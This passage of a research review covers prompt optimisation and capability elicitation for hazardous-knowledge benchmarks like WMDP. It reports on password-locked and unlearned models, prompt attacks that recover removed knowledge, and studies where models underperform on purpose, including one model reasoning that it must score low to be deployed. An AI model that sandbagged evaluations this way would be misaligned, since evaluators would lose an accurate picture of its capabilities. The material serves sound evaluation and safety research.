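| GSM8K | 83.3 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 88.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 17.6 | 18.0 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
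| Medec | 59.0 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

The new layout raised the average by 0.9 points, and asking the models to reason added another 4.8. BFRS then added 0.3 points, and MIPROv2 added nothing. Reasoning therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total gain. When Aali and colleagues pooled all the models and questions, the reasoning, BFRS and MIPROv2 prompts each beat the baseline by more than chance would explain.

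Unlike on the other benchmarks, about half of the gain on GPQA came from the layout alone. The layout raised Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4% to 55.8% and o3-mini from 57.6% to 66.6%. The most likely explanation is that the layout made the models' answers easier for HELM to parse. Because layout alone can produce gains this large on a science exam, an evaluator should check the parser before attributing any gain to a prompt search.

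The results for o3-mini are probably the best guide to current models, many of which also reason by default. That model's average score rose from 70.9% to 73.2% with the new layout, and neither the request to reason nor the two searches raised it further. The experiment may understate how much reasoning helps the other five models, because it limited their responses to fewer than 200 tokens, far below Meta's limit for WMDP.

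Prompt search sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the baseline and 68.5% with the reasoning prompt, but only 56.5% with the prompt that MIPROv2 chose. MIPROv2 had just 35 training and 35 validation questions for this benchmark, while the other benchmarks had between 62 and 100 validation questions. On 35 questions, a prompt with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score anywhere from 49% to 81%, so the choice of prompt was largely luck.

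Aali and colleagues' statement that the optimisers had no access to the test questions is doubtful for GPQA. The training and validation sets held 448 questions between them and the test set held 446, but the largest published version of GPQA has only 546. Many test questions must therefore also have been in the training or validation set. This overlap evidently helped little, since neither optimiser beat the plain reasoning prompt on GPQA.

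The team also ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o reached 73.2%, its highest score with any prompt and 5.6 points above its score with the reasoning prompt. But the six models averaged 69.6%, which was higher than the baseline and lower than their average with the reasoning prompt. Four of the six scored lower with GEPA than with a single added request to reason, so an evaluator who ran only GEPA would have underestimated them.

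A search may still be worth running, since the most expensive one in this experiment cost less than $10. A sensible evaluator would choose between the optimised prompt and a plain reasoning prompt by testing both on questions kept out of the final test.

### Changes in ranking

Prompts can also change how models rank against each other, which matters for risk ratings like Meta's and Reflection's. Aali and colleagues found that the models' order changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt instead of the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the baseline, but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. Both differences are within the sampling uncertainty of about three points for each score.

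The change for Qwen3 4B is much harder to dismiss. With the baseline prompt, it came last on every benchmark and scored almost 20 points below Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro (44.9% against 64.7%). With their best prompts, the two models were level at 68.6% and 68.5%. Most of Qwen's gain came from asking it to reason. A report based on the baseline scores would have made the smaller model look far less capable than the larger one.

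*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should optimise the prompt separately for each model, as companies do when they build products. The team, most of whom work at the software company SAP, tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public benchmarks and five internal business tasks. They used TextGrad, an optimiser that revises instructions using written criticism from another model, on all eight, and MIPRO on the three public benchmarks.

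Sadjoli and colleagues measured the changes in order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of models. It equals 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and about 0 if the old order doesn't predict the new one. Tau averaged 0.23 for TextGrad, which means that roughly six pairs in ten kept their order, and 0.36 for MIPRO.

On OpenbookQA, a four-option science exam, four of the five models were almost tied before optimisation, scoring between 95.0% and 97.4%. With 500 questions, the sampling uncertainty is nearly two points either way, so small random changes can reorder them. The one large change was Model A's rise from 66.4% to 96.8%. This didn't require an optimiser, since adding randomly chosen worked examples to the original prompt raised its score to 97.4%. The scoring program looked for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the original prompt had probably led the model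 to give many correct answers in a format the program couldn't read.

The same fault affected scores on GSM8K. With an optimised prompt, Model D, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, and from joint third place to first. In one problem, it had correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but ended by describing this as the number "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, as the answer and marked it wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to make the final answer stand out at the end, and the model received the point. Sadjoli and colleagues don't say how much of the 11.7-point gain came from fixing errors like this.

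The third public benchmark was MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that would have been the most relevant to WMDP. Its published scores after optimisation are identical to those for GSM8K for all five models, which must be a copying error. Readers therefore cannot check the ranking changes reported for MMLU against the scores.

### A cybersecurity classification task

The closest evidence on cybersecurity comes from *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2026). FAPO is an optimiser from Cisco that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study a model's failures and revise the prompt. The team tested it on CTIBench-RCM, where a model reads a description of a software vulnerability and must supply the code for the right one of 263 standard categories of weakness, without a list of options. This makes the task quite different from WMDP-Cyber, although both depend on knowledge of software flaws.

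| Model | Development set, before | Development set, after | Test set, before | Test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 76.3 | 80.4 | 63.9 | 71.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 80.4 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.0 |

The Foundation-Sec models are Cisco's own small cybersecurity models. FAPO used 173 development cases, and the test set had 827. GPT-5's gain shrank from 7.0 points on the development set to 4.0 on the test set, or about 33 cases. The test-set gain may still be slightly overstated, because FAPO's rules let the optimiser see total test scores, though not individual test cases, and this task had no separate validation set.

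GPT-5's original prompt had four lines and already asked for a brief justification, so the model had room to reason. The best prompt had 23 lines, and most of the additions were conventions used by the US National Vulnerability Database, whose staff choose among overlapping categories. One rule was to file buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, under a general category instead of a more specific one. With the original prompt, GPT-5 may have understood the flaw but lost the point by choosing the more specific label.

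WMDP probably leaves less room for such gains, because the model sees the answer options and the questions rarely depend on a particular labelling convention. On CTIBench-RCM, the same rules didn't suit every model. Extra rules interfered with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct's answer format, and its best prompt was only two lines long. The reasoning version did best with a similarly short prompt. The phrase "standard NVD abstraction level" accounted for 2.9 points in a test that isolated it.

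### Mathematics and unfinished answers

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, looked more closely at what changes when an optimised prompt raises a score. They ran two current open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on their own computers and tested them on 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and 500 Wikipedia-based questions from HotpotQA. They compared a one-line prompt with a hand-written prompt, a GEPA prompt and the output of SkillOpt, an optimiser that writes a page of advice for the model to read before each question.

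GEPA raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Both gains are larger than chance would easily explain. Neither SkillOpt nor the hand-written prompt made a significant difference to DeepSeek's score. Each raised Qwen's score by about four points, but SkillOpt's gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The prompt GEPA wrote for DeepSeek mainly tells the model to give only the final answer, in a box and in a specified form. Under the new prompt, 18 problems changed from wrong to right and four changed from right to wrong. The researchers examined all of them. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without producing a readable answer. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically correct but in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as "106" instead of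 "106 degrees". They found no case where GEPA had corrected faulty mathematics.

A higher token limit might have recovered many of the 12 answers without an optimiser. This matters for WMDP because a reasoning model can also run out of tokens on a long code question. The audit covers only DeepSeek. Qwen gained 22 correct answers and lost three, but nobody has classified the causes of these changes.

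GEPA did not improve either model's score on HotpotQA. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise, and the search for Qwen returned the original one-line prompt. SkillOpt lowered the two models' scores by 6.2 and 3.2 points, even though during its search it had raised Qwen's score on 100 selection questions from 62.0% to 77.6%.

Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that luck alone can produce when an optimiser tries several prompts and keeps the best:

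E[best apparent gain] ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k).

Here k is the number of prompts tried, n is the number of questions used to compare them, and σ measures how much the effect of a new prompt varies from question to question. In the paper's SkillOpt run with DeepSeek on MATH-500, σ was 0.24, n was 50 and k was 20, so the formula gives 8.3 points. A simulation gave a median of 6.2 points. The optimiser's apparent gain was 6.0 points, which shrank to 0.4 on the test set.

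With the same σ and k, comparing prompts on 136 WMDP chemistry questions (a third of the set) could produce an apparent gain of about five points by luck alone. That is as large as most of the real gains described above, so a score on the questions used for the search provides almost no evidence of a real gain.

### Transfer between models

In an encouraging transfer test by Agrawal and colleagues, prompts written for Qwen3 8B kept about three quarters of their benefit on GPT-4.1 mini. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Beyond the Answer*. They used a modified version of GEPA to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried them on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were GPQA and algebra with proofs that a program could check.

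| Model | GPQA, simple prompt | GPQA, optimised prompt | Algebra, simple prompt | Algebra, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 86.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91.7 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| GLM 5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 30.6 | 50.0 |

Pandey and colleagues wrote the simple prompt by hand. They also wrote a more detailed prompt, which beat the optimised one for Claude on both tasks and for GLM 5 on algebra. They infer from this that the optimised prompts contain reasoning patterns specific to DeepSeek.

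The evidence is too thin to show whether optimised prompts transfer between models. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test set probably had 36 questions. If so, DeepSeek gained only one question on GPQA, which left hardly any gain to transfer. On algebra, every model scored higher with the optimised prompt than with the simple one, which suggests partial transfer. The opposite results for GPT-5 and the small Foundation-Sec model on CTIBench-RCM are better evidence that a prompt can suit one model and hinder another.

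Prompts can also lose their benefit when they move between software systems. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) describes a case study in which a prompt produced by MIPROv2 was installed in an existing program for directing conversations to the right agent. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83% when the prompt kept DSPy's layout. A modified optimiser, given a description of the constraints and difficult cases, later reached 90.5%. An evaluator who optimises a prompt in DSPy should therefore measure the final score in the software that will produce the published result.

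### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from fixing how a model states its answer. Kassianik and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1 mini's failures in a HotpotQA development set and found 13 answers that were too wordy to match the key, eight refusals to commit to an answer and 17 wrong answers. An instruction to be brief raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and adding a rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70.3%, a total gain of 31 points. Multiple-choice exams usually offer less scope for such fixes, because a letter is easier to read than a phrase. When a model writes out its answers to WMDP, the evaluator can count the unreadable answers and refusals before searching for a better prompt, which limits how much these fixes can add. They add nothing under likelihood scoring, which doesn't use a written answer.

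Letting the model reason before it answers produces the largest gain in the HELM experiment. Aali and colleagues confirmed this on MedCalc-Bench by removing the reasoning from their optimised prompts but keeping the instructions and worked examples. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it, and GPT-4o averaged 19.9% and 26.8%. Some cybersecurity evaluations still discourage reasoning. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, uses a shared multiple-choice template with an instruction to answer with the option letter "directly". An optimiser could raise some models' scores by deleting that word and asking for working. This would not be possible under likelihood scoring, and the benefit should be small for a model that already reasons before it writes.

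Worked examples help most when the model must answer immediately. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks with 200 questions each, using prompts that asked for an answer without an explanation. The plain prompt averaged 74.5%. Adding 200 examples raised this to 77.8%, and adding the five examples most similar to each question, drawn from a pool of 300, raised it to 78.3%. Instructions rewritten by an automated optimiser averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%. The optimiser had to preserve the output format, so its prompts could not raise scores by letting the model reason first, and it used the same small model to write them.

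Examples seem to add little once a model can reason, as the 0.3-point gain from BFRS indicates. Choosing them automatically can be worse than choosing them at random. In Sadjoli and colleagues' tests, Model C scored 92.7% on GSM8K with random examples and 82.3% with the prompt and examples that MIPRO chose. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the published GEPA prompts contain no separate worked examples, while MIPROv2's contain up to four. GEPA's gains must therefore come from its instructions, including any facts they supply.

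Such facts can be general or very specific. The rules in GPT-5's vulnerability prompt apply to many cases, and GEPA's later prompts for GPQA included advice on a calculation in quantum field theory. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a much more specific GEPA prompt for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from five lines to 195 as GEPA added lessons from named tasks, including exact file paths and text that the checking program looked for. On WMDP, such facts could raise a score under either scoring procedure, since the model can read them even when it cannot write any text. They would help on held-out questions only where those questions involved the same fact or convention.

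## Prompts and models whose hazardous knowledge was locked or removed

When a new prompt raises an ordinary model's score by three points, nobody can tell whether three points was all the model had left to give. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring a model first and then training it to do worse. They know its original score, so they can calculate how much of the loss a prompt wins back:

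recovery = (elicited − suppressed) / (original − suppressed).

The suppressed score is the model's score after the training that lowered it, and the elicited score is the highest score anyone later gets from it. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5% on WMDP's biology questions. A version treated with ELM, one of several unlearning methods, scored 30.2%. Their best altered prompt raised this to 57.3%, and so recovered (57.3 − 30.2) / (66.5 − 30.2), or 75%, of the lost score.

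Correcting the three scores for guessing would not change this figure, because the correction cancels out. But recovery is misleading when the suppressed score is below 25%. Suppose a model scores 65%, then drops to 5% because it has stopped answering most questions. A prompt that got it to guess at random would raise the score to 25%, and recovery would be 33% although the model had shown no knowledge. Replacing any suppressed score below 25% with 25% avoids the problem.

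### How researchers lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. To make one, the researchers need a source of good answers (a strong model or the answer key) and a source of poor ones (usually a weaker model). They then train the strong model on a dataset with two parts:

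D = {(x, y) : y from π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y from π_strong(x)}.

Here x is a question, y is the answer the model learns to give, pwd is the password, and π_weak and π_strong are the two sources of answers. The trained model imitates the weak source when given a plain question and the strong source when given the password, so an evaluator who doesn't know the password sees only a weak model.

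If the model scores well with the password, the ability is still there, and that score is the ceiling against which to judge any elicitation method that doesn't use the password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the password this way and reports that it restored the original model's performance almost perfectly.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied when fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) would unlock such a model. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, required a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a full worked solution contains more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise. WMDP has the same format as MMLU, so it may need a similar number of examples.

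The quality of the examples also mattered. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as examples, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often fell well short of its own best performance. They point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude.

These first locked models were not designed to test prompts, and Greenblatt and colleagues call them a poor fit because they had made no special effort to help the models resist clever prompting. A successful prompt might only have shown that the lock was weak.

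### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on two kinds of locked model, ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken models. The circuit-broken models had a further round of training that altered their internal representations, not just their answers, when the password was missing. Hofstätter and colleagues expected this to make the locked ability harder to recover.

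The researchers tried prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is running. On WMDP questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. They recommended fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it. They designed most of their prompts by hand, so the experiment shows what a fairly simple prompt can recover, but not whether an optimiser would have found a better one.

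Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. They either put five solved questions in the prompt or supplied the start of the model's reply, a method called prefill. They also fine-tuned the models, either by adjusting all the weights or by training a small add-on (LoRA). The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the fine-tuning results are averages of five runs.

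| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved questions | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods beat both forms of fine-tuning by a wide margin. The training data probably explains this, so the result may not count against the recommendation to fine-tune. Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from MMLU and used only four of them in their main comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for a multiple-choice exam, and found that examples from a subject that wasn't locked didn't help much. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the first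 model when all the weights were adjusted.

The results for the circuit-broken models are harder to interpret. The base model scored 60.8% with prefill and 26.8% with the solved questions, so an evaluator who had tried only the solved questions would have concluded that it knew almost nothing. The instruct model did not do much better than guessing with either prompt. Two prompts were probably too few, because Hofstätter and colleagues recovered the ability of circuit-broken models by prompting. The 34-point gap between two standard prompts is also a good reason to search more widely, for example with an optimiser.

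Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, disagree with Hofstätter and colleagues about steering, which the earlier team did by adding a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead measured that activity while the model answered honestly, then set the corresponding part to the same value when the model was locked. On the released password-locked models, this recovered 99% and 94% of the performance gap for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. The method requires access to the model's internals and a few examples of honest behaviour, which an evaluator facing an unknown lock may not have.

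Le and colleagues' work on circuit-broken models helps explain why multiple-choice questions were easier to unlock than programming problems. On the released circuit-broken model, the same edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. A model needs far fewer of its abilities intact to choose a letter than to write a program. A multiple-choice exam can therefore detect knowledge that remains in a model even when the model can no longer express it in writing.

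Le and colleagues also built their own circuit-broken model and tried a soft prompt on it, a prompt made of numbers that training adjusts directly. It recovered at most 2% of the gap. This is the closest that any of these experiments came to testing an optimised prompt, but it was a single prompt meant to work for every question, and almost everything else the team tried on this model also failed.

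### Unlearned models

Password locks exist only in experiments, but a developer might use unlearning to make a model safer. If a changed prompt brings the hazardous knowledge back, the unlearning hid it instead of removing it.

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They had a language model rewrite the questions in various ways, or added other text, and compared the scores with those for the original wording. The table gives likelihood-scoring results for versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the best of ten altered prompts. The last column shows how much general knowledge each version kept, measured by its score on a 100-question sample of MMLU.

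| Unlearning method | Biology, original wording | Biology, best altered prompt | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

Only ELM proved vulnerable to altered prompts. The weakness appeared in ELM versions of four models from three families, where the best prompt raised the score by between 18 and 25 points. Scores for the other methods changed by less than four points, and most of that could be luck from picking the best of ten noisy scores. Altered prompts hardly affected RR, the technique used to make the circuit-broken models, here.

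The last four methods in the table resisted prompts but also have the lowest general scores. Jang and colleagues suggest that some of this resistance comes from broader damage to the model. One version scores 37% on general knowledge, so it has lost much more than its knowledge of biology.

The seven methods that withstood the altered prompts were tested only against a short list of fixed alterations, with no automated search for prompts. An optimiser guided by which rewordings worked might recover more knowledge. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues that used automated attacks to recover unlearned knowledge.

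Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran an earlier test of two methods, and added a check that turns out to matter more than the prompts. LLMU trains a model to predict hazardous text badly. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, scrambles the model's internal representation of such text. Doshi and Stickland reworded the questions or put five solved ones in the prompt, and recorded the best result. Separately, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on ordinary web pages. These are the biology scores:

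| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best altered prompt | After fine-tuning on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

Rewording the prompt produced the largest gain in the first three rows. In the fourth, including five solved questions in the prompt produced the largest gain. It almost doubled the score, but only to 21.3%, which is below the score expected from guessing. On the cybersecurity questions, none of the four models scored above 24.1% with any prompt.

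In their introduction, Doshi and Stickland report increases of up to 1,750%. That figure comes from Llama 3 unlearned with LLMU, whose score on the cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. The starting scores were extremely low because the unlearned models left most questions unanswered, and Doshi and Stickland counted those as wrong. The final score of 17.8% is still below the 25% expected from random guessing, so this model shows no recovery against that baseline.

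Changing the prompt did improve the same model's biology score. After unlearning, the model answered only about 5% of the questions, but got 59% of those right. With the best altered prompt, it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right. Measured from a 25% baseline, the prompt recovered 27% of the lost score, mostly by getting the model to answer more questions.

Jang and colleagues checked whether unlearned models generally retained knowledge that was missed when they failed to give a valid answer. Their RMU version of Zephyr gave a valid letter on only 37% of the biology questions. On the rest, the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 25% of the time, which is chance for four options. Likelihood scoring therefore found no sign of retained knowledge on those questions.

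They conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly. About 20 altered prompts raised the Zephyr version's score from 30.2% to at most 33.4%, a recovery of 9%, and probes (small classifiers that look for the answer in a model's internal activity) found nothing useful. But Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned what was apparently the same released model on web pages, and its biology score returned to within a point of the original. Ordinary web pages could hardly have taught it that much specialist biology in a short training run, so most of the knowledge must still have been there, undetected by prompts, likelihood scoring or probes.

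### Whether artificial locks resemble real ones

Results on locked models may not carry over to an ordinary model that underperforms, because the ordinary model has not been through any of this training. An artificial lock could be easier or harder to open than whatever holds back an ordinary model.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than real models that perform badly. Researchers add the lock at the end, in a short training run, so more training may remove it just as quickly. The lock is also a simple rule, while a real model's reasons for performing badly could depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues make both points and add that their models had been specially trained to do well with the password, which may have kept the good answers unusually easy to elicit.

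They tested the first point on a very small model, with 18 million parameters, trained to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some copies learned the lock from the start of training and others learned it afterwards. The copies locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but that was still a small number. This is reassuring about the direction of the result, though a toy task is weak evidence of how a large model stores its knowledge of chemistry.

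Le and colleagues tried a more natural lock, using reinforcement learning to make models answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that they were being tested. The lock used no password, and the wording of the hint changed from question to question. Their edit to the models' internal activity recovered between 95% and 101% of the performance gap in three model families. In another version, the model underperformed across a whole written answer instead of a single letter, and the edit failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency. Locks on multiple-choice answers may be easier to undo than locks on written ones.

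Models trained for experiments may be harder to evaluate than those found in practice, because some experimenters set out to defeat the evaluator. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic had one group train models to underperform while another tried to catch them. The first group trained its models to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their weakness looked convincing. Taylor and colleagues say this represents a malicious developer, and that a model that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to detect. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

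Resolving the objection would require examples of real models that hide what they know, and very few are known. The objection mostly doesn't apply to unlearned models, because a developer might actually deploy unlearning as a safeguard. When a developer reports a low WMDP score after unlearning, the results of Jang and colleagues and of Doshi and Stickland are direct evidence about how far that score can be trusted.

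### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

Taylor and colleagues found that prompting could not reliably restore the performance of their locked models, which were all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same exam fully restored all of them. Le and colleagues fine-tuned 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered 90% to 103% of the performance gap. Together with the unlearning results, these findings make fine-tuning the stronger check, because it can change the part of the model that suppresses the answer, while a prompt has to bypass it.

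Taylor and colleagues found that two kinds of fine-tuning did not restore the lost performance: training on examples from exams on which the models had not been underperforming, and training the models not to refuse. An evaluator who suspects that a WMDP score is too low should therefore train the model on some of the WMDP questions and test it on the rest. If that takes a few hundred questions, as it did on MMLU, it would use up most of the 408 chemistry questions. One example may have been enough for Taylor and colleagues because it came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and may have shown more than the letter of the answer, or because their models were much larger.

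Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, in which case the score overstates what the original model knew. This is unlikely with a handful of examples, and even less likely with ordinary web pages. Some of Taylor and colleagues' honest models also improved after fine-tuning, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been hiding anything, only that the earlier score understated what the model could easily be made to do.

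Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune a commercial model, which leaves prompting as their best option. Evaluators who can fine-tune should probably still use both methods, because prompting takes few resources, outperforms poorly matched fine-tuning on the released password-locked models, and sometimes works where fine-tuning is weak.

Fine-tuning can also fail. On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, it recovered no more than 19% of the gap, although the model scored within four points of its original level when given the password. Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can supply good examples, but it can reward only answers that the model produces. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, it worked poorly on mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. Researchers showed in 2026 that a model can also be trained to resist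 elicitation by reinforcement learning.

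## How prompts lower scores, and whether the loss can be detected

Researchers had to train their locked models to score badly, but a prompt can lower an ordinary model's score without any training. The prompt may be poorly worded for the model, tell it to underperform, or give it a reason to underperform. All three can produce the same low score on WMDP, but different people could be responsible and the remedies differ.

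### Who could lower a score

A careless evaluator is the most likely source of a prompt that suits a model badly. Nobody intends the resulting loss in score, so it is under-elicitation, not sandbagging. The loss is also hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues tried 16 system prompts on honest and sandbagging models. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model, yet some honest models gained as much from apparently random text as the sandbagging models did. Either the ordinary prompt had been lowering the honest models' scores, or the scores were too noisy to compare because the testers struggled to repeat each run often enough.

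A developer who wants a low score could use the system prompt to tell the model to underperform, and an outside tester of a commercial model may not be able to see that prompt. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed that prompts can make models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on hazardous-knowledge questions while keeping their performance on general exams. Such a developer would want to publish this combination of scores because it suggests that the model is capable but lacks dangerous knowledge.

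A model could lower its own score if the surrounding text gives it a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics research and learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Such text could reach a model without anyone intending harm. For example, if a test lets the model browse project files, one of them might explain what happens to models that score above a danger threshold.

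### A search for contexts that lower scores

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, ran the main test of whether optimisation makes such contexts more effective. It reverses the usual objective, as Agrawal and colleagues did with GEPA. The models worked in a simulated file system with two files, one containing the questions and the other describing the evaluation and its consequences. They read both files and submitted their answers with a command-line tool. Only the description changed between the three conditions:

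- Control: the description attached a penalty, unlearning, to low scores.
- Hand-written: a short description attached the same penalty to high scores.
- Optimised: another language model had rewritten the hand-written description to push scores down.

In each round, the rewriting model used the current text and past scores to produce a new version. Chaudhary scored each version on 20 samples and ran up to 10 rounds, stopping early once accuracy fell below 50%. He then tested the lowest-scoring version on 600 samples per condition, or on all 164 problems for the programming exam HumanEval. The arithmetic and GSM8K questions were multiple choice, and the MMLU questions came from its science and mathematics subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

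| Exam | Model | Control | Hand-written | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.3 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 81.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 73.5 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94.7 | 94.5 | 17.5 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 93.8 | 39.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 93.7 | 23.2 |
| Arithmetic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
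| Arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| HumanEval | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The hand-written text had little effect on scores, and the largest change on MMLU was a fall of three points, which is within the noise. The optimised texts lowered the three MMLU scores by 14 to 40 points. An evaluator who had tried only the hand-written text would have concluded that these models do not respond to incentives.

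Scores on MMLU, the exam most like WMDP, were harder to suppress than scores on arithmetic or GSM8K. Chaudhary attributes this to the models often planning to answer a knowledge question wrongly and then giving the right letter anyway. If this also happens on WMDP, its scores would fall less than the arithmetic results suggest.

Searching on 20 samples also produced unreliable estimates. With the context selected to lower its MMLU score, GPT-4o-mini scored 40% during the search and 68.2% in the final test. Selection bias also affects searches for low scores, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly due to chance.

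A fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell to 0% on MMLU and HumanEval during the search. Chaudhary left it out of the final test because it seemed to have stopped producing valid answers. A search for low scores can produce broken output as easily as deliberate errors, and GEPA's reversed search did end in broken output. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by reading the transcripts.

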